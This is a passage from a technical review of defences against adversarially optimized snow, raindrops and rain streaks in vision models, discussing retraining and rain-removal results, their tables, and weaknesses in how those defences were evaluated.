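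The results for optimized snow may somewhat overstate how well retraining protects. Schmalfuss and colleagues ran the attack on 115 frame pairs from the Sintel training set, which RAFT had trained on. The retrained networks could have seen the same scenes with random snow, although the training and test snow came from different random seeds. The random-weather tests used separate test frames.

The training snow and the test snow both had 3,000 flakes, so the experiment didn't test protection at other densities, though the renderer can easily draw them. An ordinary RAFT network's predictions change by 1.39 pixels with 1,000 random flakes, 5.03 with 3,000 and 9.81 with 5,000. Testing the retrained networks with 1,000 and 5,000 flakes would show whether their protection depends on density.

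Training with snow in half of the frames also protected against rain, which has smaller, streaked particles. It reduced the effect of random rain by 54% and of optimized rain by 26%. It made no real difference to random fog, and optimized fog became slightly more harmful. The network seems to have learned something about small bright particles that doesn't help with diffuse fog.

Training with snow in half of the frames also slightly improved accuracy on images without added snow. The error fell from 1.642 to 1.589 pixels on Sintel's cleaner test images and from 3.167 to 3.155 on its more realistic ones. Snow in every frame added a little robustness and lowered the first error further, to 1.551, but it raised the second to 3.384.

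Schmalfuss and colleagues didn't adversarially train a network for comparison, so it's unclear how much more protection optimized training snow would provide. Their attack takes 750 steps, and optimizing snow for the Sintel test set can take several days on a powerful graphics processor, so adversarial training would need a much shorter attack.

### Training on generated raindrops

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on optimized raindrops from their generative network. In each pass through the training data, they added drops to a random half of the images. They then tested the classifiers on generated drops and on real drops sprayed on glass. Attack success in the table is the share of images for which the attacker found drops that caused a misclassification.

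| Images and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Success of generated drops | Success of real drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition images, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 64.5% | 92% |
| Competition images, ResNet-50 | With drops | 73.4% | 29.0% | 69% |
| Chinese road signs, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 98.1% | 72.6% | 54% |
| Chinese road signs, ResNet-18 | With drops | 99.7% | 18.2% | 27% |
| German road signs, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 97.5% | 66.6% | 59% |
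| German road signs, ResNet-18 | With drops | 99.0% | 23.5% | 37% |

Training reduced the success of both kinds of drops on all three sets of images. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by almost 3 points but raised accuracy on clean images of road signs.

Real drops remain more successful than generated ones, partly because the test counts a five-second video as a success if even one frame misleads the network. If all frames were independent and equally likely to mislead the network, a fall in the success rate from 92% to 69% would mean that the chance per frame had fallen by 54%. The test allows up to 25 draws of generated drops per image, and the same calculation gives a 67% fall in the chance per draw. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so these numbers are rough, but protection may carry over to real drops better than the raw success rates suggest.

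The digital test probably used a weaker attack than was available. Its 64.5% success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 suggests that Liu and colleagues only redrew the generator's random numbers, which is less effective than adjusting them with gradients. The defended networks might therefore do worse against an attacker who uses their gradients.

Liu and colleagues report no drop counts or densities for training or testing. They note that the success of real drops depends on their size and density, but they didn't vary these systematically. The generator learned from photographs with many different arrangements of drops, so training probably covered a range of densities. That range is useful for a defence, but it means the results can't show whether training at one density would have been enough. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* points out that generative networks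 make the amount of rain hard to control.

Using the same generator for training and testing can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* that this made earlier evaluations of training against adverse weather too optimistic. Other evaluations used random weather, which is a poor test of the worst case. Wang and colleagues instead tested several robust training methods with physics simulators of rain and snow, on two image datasets that include street views, and found evidence of the bias from using a shared generator.

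Their criticism applies to several of the experiments above. Liu and colleagues' digital test uses the same generator as training, though their test with real drops avoids this problem. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues test on images from outside their generator but don't optimize the weather. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimize the test snow but draw it with the same renderer, flake pictures and count as in training. An independent simulator could change all three at once, which would make a drop in accuracy hard to trace to density. It would be better to vary the count within one simulator first, then repeat the test in another.

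### Removing rain before classification

Zhai and colleagues defend classifiers without retraining them, using a separate network to remove the rain from an image before classification. Such networks learn from pairs of rainy and clean images. Zhai and colleagues added optimized rain to the training pairs of two of them, PreNet and EfDeRain, to train them on streaks that are especially harmful to classifiers.

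For each training image, they generate k separate layers of optimized rain and mix them:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The weights are random and add up to 1. The program then adds R to either the clean image or the version that already has rain. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers on the 1,000 competition images. Xception is another convolutional network.

| Images given to the classifier | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
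|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Rainy | 54.5% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| After PreNet | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| After PreNet trained with optimized rain | 85.6% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 87.2% |
| After EfDeRain | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| After EfDeRain trained with optimized rain | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 87.6% |

Rain lowers Inception v3's accuracy by about 41 points. Ordinary PreNet recovers 67% of that loss, and PreNet trained with optimized rain recovers 75%. The extra gain is small but consistent, at 2.4–3.5 points for every combination of classifier and rain-removal network.

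The rainy test images contain ordinary rain, matched in area to optimized rain with a density of 0.005. The experiment trains on optimized weather and tests on unoptimized weather, the reverse of the snow experiment on RAFT, so it doesn't show how well the defence works against the rain attack itself.

The rain-removal networks were probably also trained on rain that was denser than in the test and had streaks of varying brightness. Zhai and colleagues set the density of optimized rain to 0.005 for their later experiments, so each layer presumably had about 447 seeds on an image of 299 by 299 pixels. A mixture of three layers would have about 1,341 streaks, each a third as bright on average, and adding it to an already rainy image would make the rain denser still. Zhai and colleagues don't give k, so the actual training density is uncertain.

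Some of the benefit may come from this variety rather than the optimization. For comparison, Zhai and colleagues trained the same networks with mixtures of several ordinary rain layers. The next table gives the results on two standard rain-removal datasets as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the cleaned picture is closer to the original.

| Network and dataset | No added rain | Mixed ordinary rain | Mixed optimized rain |
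|---|---|---|---|
| PreNet, Rain100H | 29.44 | 30.10 | 30.65 |
| PreNet, Rain1400 | 32.56 | 32.29 | 32.95 |
| EfDeRain, Rain100H | 30.35 | 30.62 | 31.04 |
| EfDeRain, Rain1400 | 32.06 | 32.49 | 32.72 |

On Rain100H, training on optimized mixtures improves PreNet by 1.21 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error about 24% lower. Ordinary mixtures give about half that gain. Optimized rain is better in all four rows, by 0.23–0.66 decibels, so the optimization seems to help. But the classification test doesn't include networks trained on ordinary mixtures, so it can't show how much of the 2.4–3.5 points is due to optimization.

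An attacker who knows about the defence could optimize the rain against the rain-removal network and the classifier together by passing the gradient through both. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that rain-removal networks are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, especially when the picture is already badly degraded. Heavy rain might therefore weaken this defence both by hiding more of the scene and by making the rain-removal network easier to attack. Attacking the combined system at several rain densities would test this.
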